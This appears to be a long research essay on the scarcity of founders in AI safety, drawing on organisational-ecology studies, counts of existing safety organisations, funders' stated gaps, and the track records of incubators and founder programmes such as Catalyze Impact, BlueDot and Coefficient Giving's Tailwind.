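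The growth of grants in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of the model. Manifund expects total giving to more than triple, but if founders stayed scarce, the number of new organisations should have grown much less. In May, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of projects still needed someone to start them, and that many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* made "more proactive and ambitious grantmaking" a goal for 2026, which would be less necessary if money were enough to attract founders. This evidence fits the model, but a delay would produce the same evidence, because people take time to leave their jobs and make plans. Nobody seems to have counted the organisations that started in 2026, and only a count could distinguish the two explanations.

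In Washington, money for AI policy advocacy may arrive before there are enough organisations to use it. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many lab employees to have fortunes to spend on AI policy within a year, but finds only a handful of advocacy groups ready to take the money, most of them committed to similar tactics. A new group needs time in the city, senior staff whom politicians already trust, and tested messages, none of which a donor can buy quickly. The largest groups build connections and a track record that help them raise more money, so their advantage grows.

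Leicht admits to some bias, because he liked a draft federal AI bill that prominent safety groups rejected. He also acknowledges an argument for concentration, that one coherent strategy with enough money behind it may be the only kind that wins. He cites a Democratic primary in New York as evidence against it. Supporters of AI safety spent $19 million on Alex Bores, but a rival group spent heavily to stop him, and he lost. One race doesn't prove much, but it illustrates how money from a few visible sources can attract opposition.

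### Why new organisations fail more often

An organisation that gets all four things is still fragile. This is usually called the liability of newness, a term from Stinchcombe's 1965 essay *Social structure and organizations* (reprinted in 2000). Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, summarise his reasons. People in a new organisation have to learn their roles and how to work with one another, which takes time and effort. They also have to win customers from older organisations the customers already know.

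A new evaluator of AI models would have both problems. Its staff would have to decide who designs the tests, who checks the results and who deals with the lab, which METR's staff settled years ago. The lab's engineers also already know whom to call at METR.

*"The liability of newness" revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) measured how likely new ventures are to end in their early period. Most earlier studies used business registers, which miss ventures that end before they are registered. This study instead used a survey that identified Americans in the first stages of starting a business in 2005 and interviewed them every year until 2011. About half of the 1,030 ventures ended in that time. At first, they ended at a rate of 3.1% a month, or 31% a year. By the 40th month, the rate had halved to 1.5% a month, or 17% a year.

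Founders' later actions mattered more than what they started with. Ventures were more likely to survive if their founders raised more money, established routines and made the business visible to outsiders, for example by registering it. On average, founders put in about $33,000 in the first year and another $62,000 afterwards. If the same is true in AI safety, a second grant may matter at least as much as the first, and six months is a bad time for a funder to stop.

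These results may not apply well to AI safety, since more than half of the ventures had a single owner and most had little in common with a research non-profit. The link between founders' efforts and survival held after Yang and Aldrich allowed for revenue and profit, but the causation may partly run the other way, because a founder who already expects to fail may not bother to hire an accountant. They also found that only 8% of founders who quit reported that anyone else was still working on the venture. This finding seems likely to apply more widely, since replacing a founder should be at least as hard in a field that has few of them.

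The failure rate can also fall with age even if no individual organisation becomes less likely to close. Suppose half of 100 new organisations are weak, with a 40% chance of closing each year, and half are strong, with a 10% chance. In the first year, 25 close. That leaves 30 weak and 45 strong, of which about 16 or 17, or 22%, close in the second year. The average improves because the weak ones tend to close first. According to Singh and Lumsden, one study that allowed for such hidden differences still found that older organisations were less likely to fail, so age probably has some effect of its own.

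### When the whole field is new

Someone who starts an AI safety venture has to explain a new industry as well as a new organisation, unlike someone who opens a restaurant. Aldrich and Fiol (1994), in *Fools rush in?*, argue that founders in new industries lack both cognitive legitimacy, which is how far people take this kind of organisation for granted, and sociopolitical legitimacy, which is how well it fits accepted rules and standards.

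A new AI safety organisation can lack cognitive legitimacy. For example, a landlord or an experienced office manager who has never heard of AI control may doubt that an organisation devoted to it will exist in two years. An auditor of frontier models has a problem of sociopolitical legitimacy, because there is no settled standard by which a court or regulator could recognise good work. A founder can reduce the first problem by explaining the work well, but solving the second requires agreement from many other people.

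Aldrich and Fiol think that the ordinary difficulties of being new are especially severe in an industry's first years. They call their argument speculative because hardly anyone had studied industries that failed to establish themselves. This is a serious gap, because researchers who study only surviving industries can see how the founders won acceptance but can't tell whether the founders of failed industries did the same things.

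AI safety has roots in a social movement, which is less unusual than it may seem. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, noticed that the early telephone, car and credit union industries also looked like movements, full of people devoted to a cause and a better future for everyone. He suggested that existing groups and enthusiastic recruiters might explain an industry's early growth better than market demand does. AI safety's forums and training programmes seem to fit that description. But a movement can put outsiders off. Leicht thinks a tight cluster of funders associated with effective altruism gives opponents an easy target.

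### Does each new organisation make the next one easier?

As a young field grows, starting another organisation in it first becomes easier and then harder. Haveman and David (2008) explain in *Ecologists and institutionalists* that when there are few organisations of a certain kind, each new one makes the kind more familiar, which encourages others to start. Once there are many, a new one adds little familiarity but still competes for money, staff and customers. Sociologists call this density dependence, where density is the number of organisations.

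One common version makes the founding rate proportional to exp(aN − bN²), where N is the number of existing organisations and a and b are positive numbers that researchers estimate from data. The aN term represents growing familiarity, and the bN² term represents competition. Competition depends on N² because the number of possible rivalries grows much faster than the number of organisations. Ten organisations form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

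The founding rate is highest when aN − bN² is highest. The slope of that expression is a − 2bN, which is zero when N = a/(2b). The founding rate rises with each new organisation up to that number, then falls with each one after it. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.0001, the rate peaks at 100 organisations, where it is 2.7 times the rate in an empty field. At 200 organisations, it is the same as in an empty field.

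Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the idea on 479 foundings of American national labour unions between 1836 and 1985. They used a slightly different formula, in which the founding rate is proportional to N^α × exp(βN²). With their estimates of 0.423 for α and −0.000021 for β, the rate peaks at about 100 unions, where it is about twice the rate at 10 unions. By their formula, the rate would fall back to its 10-union level at about 260 unions, but the number of unions never passed 211.

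They explain the rising part of the curve by noting that often only insiders know how to run a certain kind of organisation, so future founders can learn only at existing ones. AI safety founders who previously worked at a lab or took part in MATS are examples. They attribute the falling part to the supply of organisers, members and patrons being used up.

In the union study, the number of unions also levelled off about 40 years before membership began to grow explosively. AI safety could likewise gain much more money and staff while the number of organisations hardly changes. The growth of industrial unions, which recruited everyone at a workplace, reduced the founding of craft unions, which recruited one occupation each. The growth of safety teams at frontier labs might similarly reduce the founding of small research groups, though nobody seems to have studied this.

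Researchers have since tested density dependence on breweries, newspapers, banks and many other kinds of organisation. According to Carroll, the overwhelming majority of tests support it, and most exceptions come from flawed studies that left out an industry's early years. Carroll helped develop the theory, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is open about several problems:

- Researchers infer familiarity from the founding rate and don't measure it directly.
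- The basic model counts a tiny firm and a giant equally. Carroll replies that later studies allowed for size and still found the pattern.
- Two organisations in the same field may hardly compete at all.
- The model can't explain the collapse of some mature industries. The number of American car makers fell from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945.

A later meta-analysis, *Organizational Form Emergence* (Journal of Management), is less encouraging for AI safety. It found that existing organisations encourage new ones on average, but that the effect varies widely and tends to be stronger in manufacturing and in for-profit industries. The proposed explanation is that people accept an organisation sooner when its goals are simple and they can see what it produces. Much AI safety work is non-profit and aims to prevent an event that nobody can observe, so acceptance may grow slowly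 there.

Nobody seems to have tested density dependence on AI safety, but the founding dates on McAleese's technical list allow a rough attempt. Fourteen of the listed organisations began in 2022, ten in 2023 and fifteen in 2024. Since 25 existed at the start of 2022 and 49 at the start of 2024, foundings per existing organisation fell from 0.56 in 2022 to 0.31 in 2024. This could mean that competition for founders and funders had begun to slow the founding of new organisations.

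But the list is a poor basis for that conclusion. New organisations are hard to find, so the later years are probably the least complete. The list also records only three closures since 2000, and leaves out all the failed projects whose founders publicly explained what happened, such as Arkose and Elverlin's company. If AI safety organisations fail nearly as often as the ventures in Yang and Aldrich's survey, the list must be missing many that started and closed. The peak of 100 for unions also doesn't mean that AI safety, with roughly 115 organisations in 2025, has passed its own peak, because each industry has a different a and b.

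Carroll's work also suggests that a founder might have an advantage in a country with no AI safety evaluator. He argues that familiarity spreads across borders more easily than competition does. European car makers benefited from the acceptance of cars in other countries but competed mainly at home. The founder could similarly point to METR's reputation without competing with METR for local staff. The advantage may be smaller than it was for car makers, since AI safety organisations can hire remotely and most apply to the same funders.

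### What people have built

McAleese gave each technical organisation one category. Adding up the 66 on his list that were still active in 2025 gives this breakdown:

| Kind of work | Organisations | FTEs | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 15 | 190 | 13 |
| Safety of language models | 14 | 82 | 6 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 10 | 122 | 12 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 4 |
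| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 33 |
| Safety of systems that learn from rewards | 3 | 29 | 10 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Everything else | 11 | 41 | 4 |

The categories are crude. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff are counted under interpretability, which has 82 people without them. Half of the evaluation staff work at the UK AI Security Institute. AI security is certainly larger than the table shows, because McAleese counted only three people each at Lakera and Gray Swan and left out companies such as Alice and WitnessAI. Nobody seems to have published a newer breakdown.

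Non-technical organisations are even more alike. McAleese classed 33 of the 45 as research or governance organisations, and these employ 384 of the 489 people. Nine do advocacy and employ 79 people. One supports whistleblowers, and one is a watchdog with a single employee.

Research groups are common partly because they need to meet fewer conditions. A group that publishes papers can begin without a customer, so it needs only three of the four. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, the group has a 12.5% chance of meeting all three, twice the chance of a venture that needs all four. Many of its possible founders are already researchers, and a few people with a small grant can produce a first paper.

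Starting a group at a university is easier still, because the professor usually already has a salary and a supply of students. It may mean little more than the professor choosing a new subject. About 15 of the 66 organisations in the table are university groups, and counting them makes the field look more entrepreneurial than it is.

Many people work on evaluations, but at a fairly small number of organisations. Labs and governments buy evaluations, and funders can see a test score. Researchers who can run experiments on models already have most of the skills needed to test them.

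Funders may have encouraged this. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, reports that 68% of $28 million in recorded technical safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. This is weak evidence, and $28 million is only a sixth of what Coefficient committed to technical safety and related work that year. Still, about $19 million in grants would have been large compared with the size of the evaluation groups at the time.

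AI security has a different advantage because ordinary businesses buy it, and venture funds will invest before a company has customers. Founders can also hire software engineers who have no special interest in AI safety, so the shortage of committed staff affects them less.

Once a kind of organisation is familiar, the institutions around it may favour more of the same. In a study of independent power companies in the United States, *Risky Business?*, Sine and Tolbert found that state trade associations increased foundings of companies with established technologies more than those with new ones. AI safety's training programmes could unintentionally have a similar effect, because a programme that pairs newcomers with researchers will mostly produce people who know how to start a research group.

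### What funders say is missing

Muehlhauser wanted people to start dozens of projects, including a highly credible company scorecard, technology to verify agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. He also wanted better monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. McAleese lists one organisation under chain-of-thought monitoring, Geodesic, which has four people.

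A company scorecard grades labs on safety so that customers, investors and politicians can compare them. It needs no advanced technology and not much money. The watchdog on McAleese's list, AI Lab Watch, was run by the equivalent of one person. A larger index, published by the Future of Life Institute, already existed when Muehlhauser wrote. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the index had given bad grades to Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, among others. McAleese classes the institute as an advocacy group, and its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune that companies should have to convince experts that their models are safe before selling them.

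The obstacle to a credible scorecard is most likely finding the right founder. Even if Tegmark is right about regulation and the grades are fair, a lab with a bad grade can dismiss it as a campaigner's work. A credible scorecard needs a leader whom both the labs and their critics trust, and enough money from people who don't own shares in the labs. Someone with that reputation probably has several other good offers. Muehlhauser evidently didn't think the existing index had filled the gap, and there is no clear sign that anyone has since.

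Verification technology would let each party to an AI agreement check that the others are keeping it. For example, two governments might agree not to train models above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other's data centres weren't secretly training larger ones, but neither would want inspectors to copy its models or learn military secrets. A solution might combine devices that record what chips are doing, mathematical methods that prove a fact without revealing anything else, and visits by inspectors.

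The main obstacle to starting a verification organisation is the lack of a customer. Governments have little reason to buy a way of checking an agreement they haven't made, but they may refuse to make one they can't check. A grant can pay for the work until there is a buyer, but the founder also needs an unusual mix of specialists. If a chip engineer, a cryptographer and a former weapons inspector each independently have a 50% chance of accepting a job, the chance that all three accept is one in eight. McAleese's list has no category for verification, and it's unclear how much of the gap has been filled since.

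There has been more activity in auditing. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that calls for independent safety audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. That target is about $464,000 per person per year, which may reflect the cost of competing with labs for experts. Its backers include Coefficient Giving, Ralston, the insurer AIUC, and current and former employees of frontier labs.

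AVERI shows how the chances of overcoming different obstacles can be linked. Brundage's time at OpenAI made him credible to funders, and probably made it easier to recruit. But AVERI mainly promotes audits, so it doesn't by itself add many people who can do them. Four months later, Muehlhauser asked for "additional" auditors, so he presumably thought there were too few.

For auditors, the obstacle has changed from a lack of customers to a lack of people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them and have no financial interest in a lab. Brundage expected that insurers or investors might create demand for audits, but the Illinois law and the White House accord have begun to do so first. There may also be room for small specialist firms. Singh and Lumsden describe a theory that when a few large generalists dominate the centre of a market, small specialists survive more easily at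 its edges. If large accounting firms come to dominate AI audits, a small firm could still do well by testing for one danger better than they can, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

Leicht would add to the list political groups that could persuade national security conservatives, moderates who favour technology, or left-wing populists who won't work with anyone close to the labs. He says the obstacles are a shortage of trusted senior staff and the time a new group needs to earn a reputation. He suggests that donors announce now what they intend to fund, so that founders can start before the money arrives.

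### Are the missing projects just bad ideas?

A gap may exist because founders are scarce, or because capable people considered the project and decided that it wouldn't work. A funder's list of missing organisations is only the opinion of a few people, and nobody has yet tested it by trying to run the organisations.

In an ordinary market, an idea that nobody has built is often a bad one. If half of 1,000 ideas are good, and founders build 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones, 50 good and 495 bad ideas remain, so only 9% of the unbuilt ideas are good. In AI safety, the share of good ideas that get built may be closer to the 6% in the simple model. That would leave 470 good ideas and 495 bad ones, so 49% of the unbuilt ideas would be good, almost the same as the original 50%. The absence of an organisation in AI safety is therefore very weak evidence that an idea is bad. It isn't evidence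 that the idea is good either, so each idea has to be judged on its merits.

Auditing has the best case of the three because it now has committed customers. A company that set out to sell audits in 2024 would have had a reasonable idea, but it would have been early.

The case for a scorecard is less certain, because a scorecard helps only if somebody acts on the grades. The case would be stronger if any lab had changed a policy after a bad result in the existing index, or if any large customer had used the grades to choose a supplier. If neither has happened, a more credible version might still be ignored.

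Verification technology would be extremely valuable if governments wanted an agreement but couldn't otherwise trust one another, and nearly worthless if they never tried to reach one. A funder with a billion dollars a year should probably pay for several attempts, but a founder who agrees completely with the funder about the idea might still reasonably refuse to spend five years on it.

Coefficient is better placed than any outsider to find out which explanation is right. It has been approaching possible founders about particular projects, and some must have turned it down. If most of those who declined preferred another job, a shortage of founders is the main constraint. If several well-informed people separately said that the same project wouldn't work, Coefficient should reconsider it.

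## Do incubators and founder programmes help?

An incubator helps people find a co-founder, an idea and their first money. An accelerator does much the same for companies that already exist. If a founder needs a team, money, staff and users all at once, these programmes should be able to help more than a grant alone, because they try to make several of these easier to get. Their results are hard to judge, though, mostly because they choose people who already look likely to succeed.

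### From application to first money

Catalyze Impact is a non-profit that ran its first incubator in London. Its 2023 funding appeal, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, proposed bringing up to 20 people together for three months at a cost of $635,000, or nearly $32,000 each. Some would be researchers with a proposal for an organisation, and others generalists with experience of running things. A panel of experts would help judge the proposals. Participants would spend the first month online, doing assignments together to find out whether they got on, and the next two in London, building their organisations and preparing to pitch to donors.

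Catalyze had the same trouble raising money as the founders it wanted to help. By mid-2024 it had about $130,000, enough to run what it called an adjusted version of its programme from November 2024 to February 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, this pilot had more than 200 applicants. Eleven organisations emerged from it.

Matching co-founders may be the hardest step. When BlueDot invited seven people to its London office for five days in autumn 2025, it hoped that at least one pair would start something together. By the end of the first day, the staff could see that none would. They thought everyone was capable, but they hadn't screened for people who might suit each other. BlueDot now asks applicants to bring a friend, colleague or existing co-founder, and only occasionally accepts someone alone. This is probably a better use of the week, but it does little for people who can't find a co-founder.

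The week is also a quick test of ideas. Under the plan in BlueDot's *Announcing Incubator Week v2*, participants spend Monday working out step by step how an AI disaster might happen. By Tuesday evening they should have called leading experts on their chosen problem. They develop a response, write a pitch on Thursday and ask BlueDot for money on Friday. Five days is long enough for an expert to point out an obvious flaw, but far too short to find out whether a large company or a lab will buy anything.

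BlueDot can pay a successful team within two weeks. It gave £50,000 to Exona, a start-up from the first group developing a way to price the risks of AI models, which then raised more money and began hiring. Catalyze Impact instead introduces founders to outside donors. Its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* describes a group of donors who consider three to six proposals in each round, typically for $50,000 to $300,000. Donors who don't feel able to judge the proposals can leave the choice to an expert. These introductions should matter most to newcomers, who may not know whom to ask for money.

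### Seven programmes compared

The programmes differ most in how early they start and whether they buy shares. Entrepreneur First, a London investor, starts with individuals who have no company. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced a version for "defensive acceleration", meaning technology that protects people from threats such as pandemics, cyberattacks and powerful AI. Y Combinator mostly takes existing companies and invests a standard $500,000, according to Sacra's *Productizing founder formation at Entrepreneur First*. Halcyon Futures, both a non-profit and a venture firm, looks for people accomplished in business, policy or research and persuades them to start something.

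| Programme | Length | Money offered | Legal form of ventures | Reported numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | 3 months for the pilot, now individual support | Access to donors, and a stipend on request | Either, mostly non-profit in the pilot | About 15 organisations |
| Seldon Lab | 12 weeks | Investment, amount unclear | Companies | 6 teams in the second group |
| Halcyon Futures | No fixed length | Grants and investments | Either | Over 20 organisations |
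| Constellation Founders Residency | 6 months | None | Either, mostly non-profit | 3 to 6 teams in each group |
| Entrepreneur First, defensive track | 12 weeks, and 12 more if it invests | Living costs, then $250,000 | Companies | No figure |
| BlueDot's Incubator Week | 5 days | Grants up to $200,000 | Either, mostly non-profit | 50 participants |
| Y Combinator | About 3 months | $500,000 | Mostly companies | No separate figure for AI safety |

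None of them seems to publish the number of its AI safety ventures that are still active, which would be more useful than the number started. The *Founder Toolkit* lists other programmes, including the Future of Life Foundation, which is an incubator, and 5050, a 12-to-14-week programme for scientists and engineers.

Entrepreneur First pays $125,000 for 8% of a company, which values it at about $1.6 million. It invests another $125,000 that turns into shares later, on the best terms the company gives any investor in the meantime. In 2024, Microsoft added up to $350,000 in cloud credits for each start-up in the defensive group. The credits would help a company with large computing bills if they cover the models it needs. A founder who wants this kind of support has to form a company, perhaps before knowing whether the work will sell.

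Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organisations, has moved in the opposite direction to BlueDot. Its earlier incubator lasted four months and accepted people who were still looking for an idea. For the residency that starts in January 2027, Constellation wants founders who have already tested a plan, and it expects most of them to have funding. They will get desks, introductions, help with hiring and a staff adviser, but no lessons. Constellation argues that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that the difficult stage comes between having a plan and having an organisation. The residency will probably help with first hires, since possible recruits work in the same building. But it will mostly take founders who have already overcome two of the four obstacles, so it should have a high success rate even if it does little for them.

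Adding up the programmes' totals would count some ventures more than once. Seldon counts Andon Labs among its companies, but Andon Labs had already been through Y Combinator and changed its business there. Luthien appears in both Catalyze's first group and Seldon's second. TamperSec, another of Catalyze's organisations, also had support from Entrepreneur First's defensive track, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Impact Academy. Each programme or funder may have helped, but they can't all take full credit for the same venture.

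Funding totals can also mislead. Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* repeats the founder's claim that Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations in two years and helped them raise over $300 million. That averages about $15 million each, but two companies could account for most of it. Halcyon also recruits people with impressive careers, who would find it easier than most to raise money even without its help.

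### The eleven organisations from Catalyze

Catalyze Impact introduced its pilot group in early 2025 with the sums each organisation hoped to raise:

| Organisation | What it planned to do | Legal form at the time | Amount sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Model how AI agents could cause harm, and test safeguards against them | Probably non-profit | $400,000 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | Build a platform to automate safety research | Company | $400,000 |
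| TamperSec | Build a box that detects tampering with AI chips | Company | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Record mouse brains in detail, to help build computer models of brains | Company | Not stated |
| More Light | Protect people who report wrongdoing at frontier labs | Non-profit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Use AI agents to do safety research | Probably non-profit | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Turn AI control research into usable products | Non-profit | $500,000 |
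| Live Theory | Develop research methods and tools that AI can adapt to each situation | Non-profit | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Test how AI agents behave over days or weeks | Probably non-profit | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Aintelope | Simulate brain-like mechanisms that might make AI cooperative | Non-profit | 475,000 (no currency given) |
| AI Leadership Collective | Train lab employees to improve safety at work | Non-profit | $264,000 to $532,000 |

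Three of the projects were companies, five were non-profits and three expected to become non-profits. This variety is encouraging because several of them differ from the research groups that dominate the field. TamperSec, for example, makes hardware that could help verify an international agreement, one of the gaps Muehlhauser identified.

Seven of the 11 listed only one founder, which is surprising for a programme designed largely to match co-founders. Two of those solo founders, Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta of Lyra, then started Coordinal Research together. Mehta said he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze, and credited its matching, mentoring and introductions. This is the clearest case of the programme causing an organisation to exist. But Coordinal's co-founders later parted, and Mehta gave up in early 2026.

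Some months after the pilot, Catalyze reported that its donors had given almost $190,000 to Luthien, $110,000 to Coordinal and $15,000 to Wiser Human. The total, about $315,000, is less than a quarter of the $1.4 million these teams had originally sought together. The teams may have raised more elsewhere. Luthien, for example, also had a grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

AI Leadership Collective seems to have changed its plan. A few months later, one of its founders said that she and her co-founder had secured initial funding for an AI safety communications project. Luthien, by then a public benefit corporation, presented its work at Seldon's demo day in April 2026. Public information about the others is too patchy to show how many of the 11 have survived.

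Before the programme began, Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of its organisations, or four of the 11, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. It now says that it has incubated about 15 organisations and that most have raised "6 or 7 figures". This could mean that several passed $1 million or that only one did. Catalyze could settle this by publishing the amounts.

On average, participants estimated that the programme had brought their plans forward by about 11 months. At the end of the London phase, 85% thought their time there had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These answers are good evidence that participants liked the programme, but much weaker evidence of its effect, because nobody can observe what participants would have done without it.

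### Looking for founders directly

Coefficient Giving has tried to find founders without making them join a programme. In late 2025 it advertised for recruiters to find people to lead projects its grantmakers wanted but had little time to recruit for themselves. The projects included a better system for reporting AI incidents and ways for governments to calm a crisis, and founders could reshape them to fit their strengths and views. Coefficient Giving hoped to hire several recruiters and offered $5,000 for referring a successful candidate for the recruiter role. Muehlhauser, who wrote the advertisement, thought similar searches had been a great success in the past, but gave no numbers.

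Coefficient Giving launched a much larger public search, *Project Tailwind*, in September 2026. It asks for "philanthropic founders", meaning people with the drive to build an organisation who care more about solving a problem than getting rich. Coefficient is also sending out talent scouts, paying for successful referrals, approaching people directly and holding pitch days with other organisations.

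Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop and test an idea, and build a team | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Start with an exceptional team, or expand a proven organisation | Not stated |

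The smallest Tailwind grant is as large as the largest from BlueDot's Incubator Week. Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, and those whose idea is going well after three months can ask for more funding straight away. This should make it much easier to leave a good job, and gives founders more time before they have to raise money again. Applicants don't need a legal entity for a first grant, and can propose something that isn't on Coefficient's list. Coefficient will also consider public benefit corporations, but doesn't expect to fund other companies.

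Tailwind's founders can come from several backgrounds, including machine learning, security, auditing and running large events. Coefficient advises them to speak to people already working on the problem before starting, because creating a team inside an existing organisation is sometimes better than founding a new one.

The main weakness is that rejected applicants could learn as little as Arkose did from its rejections. Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission, and it automatically removes those that its systems judge to be written by AI or unrelated to catastrophic risk. It may also stop accepting submissions if it gets too many. Giving the more promising applicants even a brief reason for rejection would help them improve the idea or take it elsewhere.

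Coefficient doesn't appear to have announced any organisations funded through Tailwind yet, but after three months it is too early to expect much. If most of the first grants go to people who were already planning to found something, Tailwind will have made their organisations larger or sped them up. To show that it had reduced the shortage of founders, Coefficient would need to find people who had no such plans before it contacted them.

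### Why didn't the best-known charity incubator do this?

Ambitious Impact, formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, has spent years starting charities, mostly in global health and animal welfare. When it set up a programme for for-profit start-ups instead of one for AI safety, a critic on the EA Forum complained that it had entered an extremely competitive business while talented safety researchers couldn't find jobs. The critic suspected that insiders knew why organisations concerned with the long-term future were hard to incubate, but kept quiet to avoid embarrassing people who had failed.

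A simpler explanation is that Ambitious Impact's staff were sceptical of the kind of evidence behind AI as a cause. Joey Savoie, a co-founder, had already said that this was the main reason none of them, including him, considered AI their top cause. Staff who doubt the value of AI safety would be poor judges of which AI safety organisations to start, so the decision seems reasonable, but it is very weak evidence about whether someone else could do it well.

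The critic still had a point about openness. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which tried to help people start organisations focused on the long-term future, began in 2020 and lasted only about a year. Later programmes could save time if earlier ones explained in detail which parts had worked, as BlueDot did after its first week.

Ambitious Impact has also influenced the field indirectly. Training for Good, a charity it incubated, later ran two AI-related fellowships. Alexandra Bos, who started Catalyze, had reached roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Ambitious Impact's programme.

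Someone else in the discussion doubted that a shortage of organisations was the real problem. They thought a new research group would only compete for the same few research managers, and that few projects seem clearly beneficial. Both problems would limit an incubator, but a good one could reduce both by recruiting managers from outside the field and persuading founders to drop weak ideas early.

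A more difficult objection, from a reader of Catalyze's original plans, is that a programme to create safety organisations may not make the world better, even if having more of them would. The most valuable organisations may be the hardest to start, and a programme that makes starting any organisation slightly easier will still mostly produce the easy ones. The reader also thought that six months of funding to explore new approaches puts anyone who takes a risk at a disadvantage, because the organisation may close if nothing works. Two years would be more realistic. Tailwind's first grants are a little short of that, but much closer to it than most earlier offers.

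### Help or selection?

Suppose 200 people apply to a programme. Twenty of them each have a 50% chance of building a lasting organisation without help, and the other 180 each have a 5% chance. If the programme picks those 20 and does nothing for them, it can still expect ten lasting organisations, and its 50% success rate will look far better than the 5% among the people it rejected. If it helps them and raises their chance to 60%, it can expect 12, so its list of successes would look almost the same as if it had done nothing.

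Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked Seldon Labs what difference it had made to its first group of companies. Seldon had advertised that these companies went on to raise more than $10 million. Its co-founder, Esben Kran, answered that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is under 6% of that total. He also said that Seldon had led to Workshop Labs' successful funding round and had blocked a predatory investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission within two years. These claims are much better than the ones Seldon advertised because they describe what it changed, though Kran has an obvious interest in them and the 40% can only be a guess.

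Kran's answer also partly supports the view that good founders don't need much help. He said Seldon had less effect on its companies' strategy because the founders had strong, mostly good opinions of their own. But he also listed practical help with investors, hiring and legal form, which founders with excellent research plans may still need.

Researchers studying ordinary start-ups have found ways to separate the effect of a programme's help from its selection of promising companies. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) examines Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gave young companies about $40,000 and shared office space and took no shares. Judges scored the applicants, and the programme admitted roughly the top 100 in each round. The companies ranked 100th and 101st were probably very similar, but only the 100th got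 in. Comparing companies just above and below the cut-off therefore gives a fair estimate of the programme's effect on them.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that the money and office space helped by themselves. A smaller group, chosen through a pitch competition, also received training, mentoring and regular checks on their progress. For companies near the cut-off in that competition, the full package significantly increased fundraising and growth. This suggests that AI safety programmes should take advice and accountability as seriously as money. But the result applies most directly to companies near the cut-offs, so it can't show whether the best applicants needed help.

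Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2020), in *Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?*, compared companies that went through American accelerators with others that had almost got in, and also interviewed people involved. They concluded that accelerators can help, and that choosing good companies or lending them a well-known name doesn't explain all of the benefit. Much of it came from what founders learned by consulting many mentors, customers and other founders in a short period, often before committing to a plan.

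Both studies make it more likely that the AI safety programmes do some good, but founders in the field may learn less from the same amount of advice. An experienced mentor can tell an ordinary start-up why customers aren't buying. Mentors in AI safety often disagree about which problems matter, and founders can't use sales figures to find out which of them is right.

AI safety incubators could run a similar test, and those with more good applicants than places could improve on it by choosing among them at random. Suppose a programme finds 40 suitable people, admits 20 by lottery and follows all 40 for two years. If 12 of those admitted and 8 of the others are then running useful organisations, the difference is 20 percentage points. With so few people, the margin of error is about 30 points either way, so the result could easily be luck. Pooling the results of ten lotteries of this size across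 several programmes would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

That would take years, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as a useful organisation. As a simpler first step, every programme could record its strongest rejected applicants and check a year later what they had started, and Catalyze, Seldon and BlueDot already have the names they would need.
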